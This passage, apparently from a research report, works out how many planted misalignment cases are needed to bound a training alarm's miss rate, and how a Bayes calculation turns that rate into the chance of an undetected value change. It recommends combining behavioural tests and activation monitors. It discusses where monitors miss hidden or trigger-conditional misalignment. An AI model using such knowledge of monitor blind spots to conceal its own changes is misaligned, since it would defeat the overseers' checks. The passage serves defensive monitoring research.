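Showing that the alarm misses fewer than 10% of planted changes takes 29 tests without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299. By the same calculation, showing that fewer than 2% of benign runs set off the alarm takes 149 benign runs without a false alarm.

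With 59 tests for each of the four kinds of run, the team needs 236 planted runs and 236 benign ones. That is realistic for small models and short fine-tuning runs, but not for full-scale training. The team could start with five runs of each kind. If the alarm misses most of them at a covered fraction of 0.1%, the team doesn't need another 54 runs to show that it is unreliable at that fraction.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent, but planted changes may be too similar for that. The trait-space monitor eventually flagged all 24 dangerous runs. If those runs are independent, the upper bound on the share it would never flag is 11.7%. But the 24 runs consist of only eight combinations of model and dataset, each repeated with three seeds. If the repeats add no information, the bound rises to 31%. Counting late alarms as misses gives four misses in 24 runs and an upper bound of 34%,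 even if all 24 runs are independent.

Models with emergent misalignment may also share internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks the attention heads in several such models by their link to misalignment and finds that three of the five highest-ranked positions recur in every model. If 59 models all became misaligned through the same heads, testing the alarm on them would be closer to repeating one test 59 times than to running 59 independent tests. It is therefore better to plant ten kinds of change six times each than one kind 60 times.

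The other limitation is that the bound covers only changes like the planted ones, however many tests a team runs, and the team can plant only changes it has thought of. If the alarm caught every model planted to give reckless financial advice, the team still would not know whether it would catch a model that has learned to hide its mistakes from reviewers.

### From a miss rate to a belief

The miss rate alone doesn't tell a team how worried to be when the alarm hasn't fired. That also depends on how likely a change was to begin with. Let π be the chance of a change before looking at the alarm, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, all counted per run. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a change happened although the alarm didn't fire is

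πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Take π = 10% and f = 2%, and imagine 1,000 runs. In 100 of them the model's values change, and in 900 they don't. Of the 900, 882 produce no alarm. The rest depends on the miss rate:

| Miss rate | Changed runs without an alarm | Chance of a change if there is no alarm | Chance of a change if there is an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.8 of 100 | 0.2% | 85% |
| 50% | 50 of 100 | 5.4% | 74% |
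| 90% | 90 of 100 | 9.3% | 36% |

With a miss rate of 1.8%, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a change from 10% to 0.2%. With a miss rate of 90%, it lowers the chance only to 9.3%, so the team learns almost nothing. An alarm can still be worth acting on in that case, since it would raise the chance from 10% to 36%.

Someone who knows nothing about the miss rate might treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The average is 50%, so the answer is again 5.4%. If an untested alarm doesn't go off, worry should therefore fall modestly at most, and less if there is reason to expect a change that the alarm can't detect.

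The 0.2% is also too optimistic for the trait-space monitor itself, because it is based on the 1.8% miss rate per checkpoint, and the question is usually about a whole run. With the 11.7% bound from the 24 dangerous runs instead, the chance of a change after no alarm is 1.3%, about six times as high. The false alarm rate also has to be converted from checkpoints to runs. If each of 13 checkpoints independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 23% of benign runs would set off at least one.

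An average miss rate can hide large differences between kinds of change. Suppose half of the possible changes are open, and the alarm misses 1.8% of them, while the other half are hidden, and it misses 90% of them. With the same 10% prior, the chance of a change after no alarm is 4.9%, and hidden changes account for 98% of that remaining risk. Further tests should then look for hidden changes, because the absence of an alarm already makes open ones very unlikely.

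### When to add other tests

Before a run starts, a team can decide what chance of a change it would accept when the alarm does not go off, and calculate the highest miss rate that allows. If the prior chance of a change is 10% and the false alarm rate is 2%, keeping that chance to 1% requires a miss rate of at most 8.9%. To establish this miss rate with 95% confidence, the alarm must detect all of 33 planted changes. Keeping the chance to 0.1% requires a miss rate of at most 0.88%, and the alarm must detect all of 338 planted changes. A team that hasn't shown that its alarm meets the required miss rate for the kind of change in question should not rely on the alarm alone.

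That leads to some fairly simple rules:

- If nobody has measured the miss rate for a kind of change, run behavioural tests for it at regular checkpoints, whether or not the alarm fires. At present this applies to every landscape alarm and every change of values.
- If the alarm catches planted changes only above some covered fraction, such as 10%, add behavioural tests on every category of input that falls below it in the measurement data.
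- If the training data include a narrow set of doubtful examples, test the model on prompts that resemble those examples. *Conditional misalignment* warns that triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance, but the bad training data are a sensible place to look for them.
- If the alarm misses changes that an activation monitor catches on the same planted runs, add the activation monitor.
- If the model, the training method or the starting point changes, repeat some of the planted tests before trusting the old miss rate.

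Activation monitors suit frequent checks because they take little computation once calibrated. The trait-space monitor needs one pass over 115 prompts per checkpoint, whereas a behavioural evaluation has to generate full answers and have another model grade them. Other evidence suggests that activations are useful for monitoring. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found an internal "toxic persona" feature that predicts whether a model will show emergent misalignment. They also produced this misalignment through reinforcement learning, which the trait-space test did not cover, so a team that uses reinforcement learning should plant some of its changes that way.

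How much a second alarm helps depends on whether it misses the same changes as the first. If each alarm misses half of all changes and their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter. With 2% false alarms each, the chance of a change when neither fires is then 2.8%, compared with 5.4% when a single alarm doesn't fire. If both miss the same changes, the second alarm adds only false alarms. A landscape alarm and an activation monitor could easily miss the same changes if both use prompts without the trigger. The team should therefore run both on the same planted models and count the changes that neither catches.
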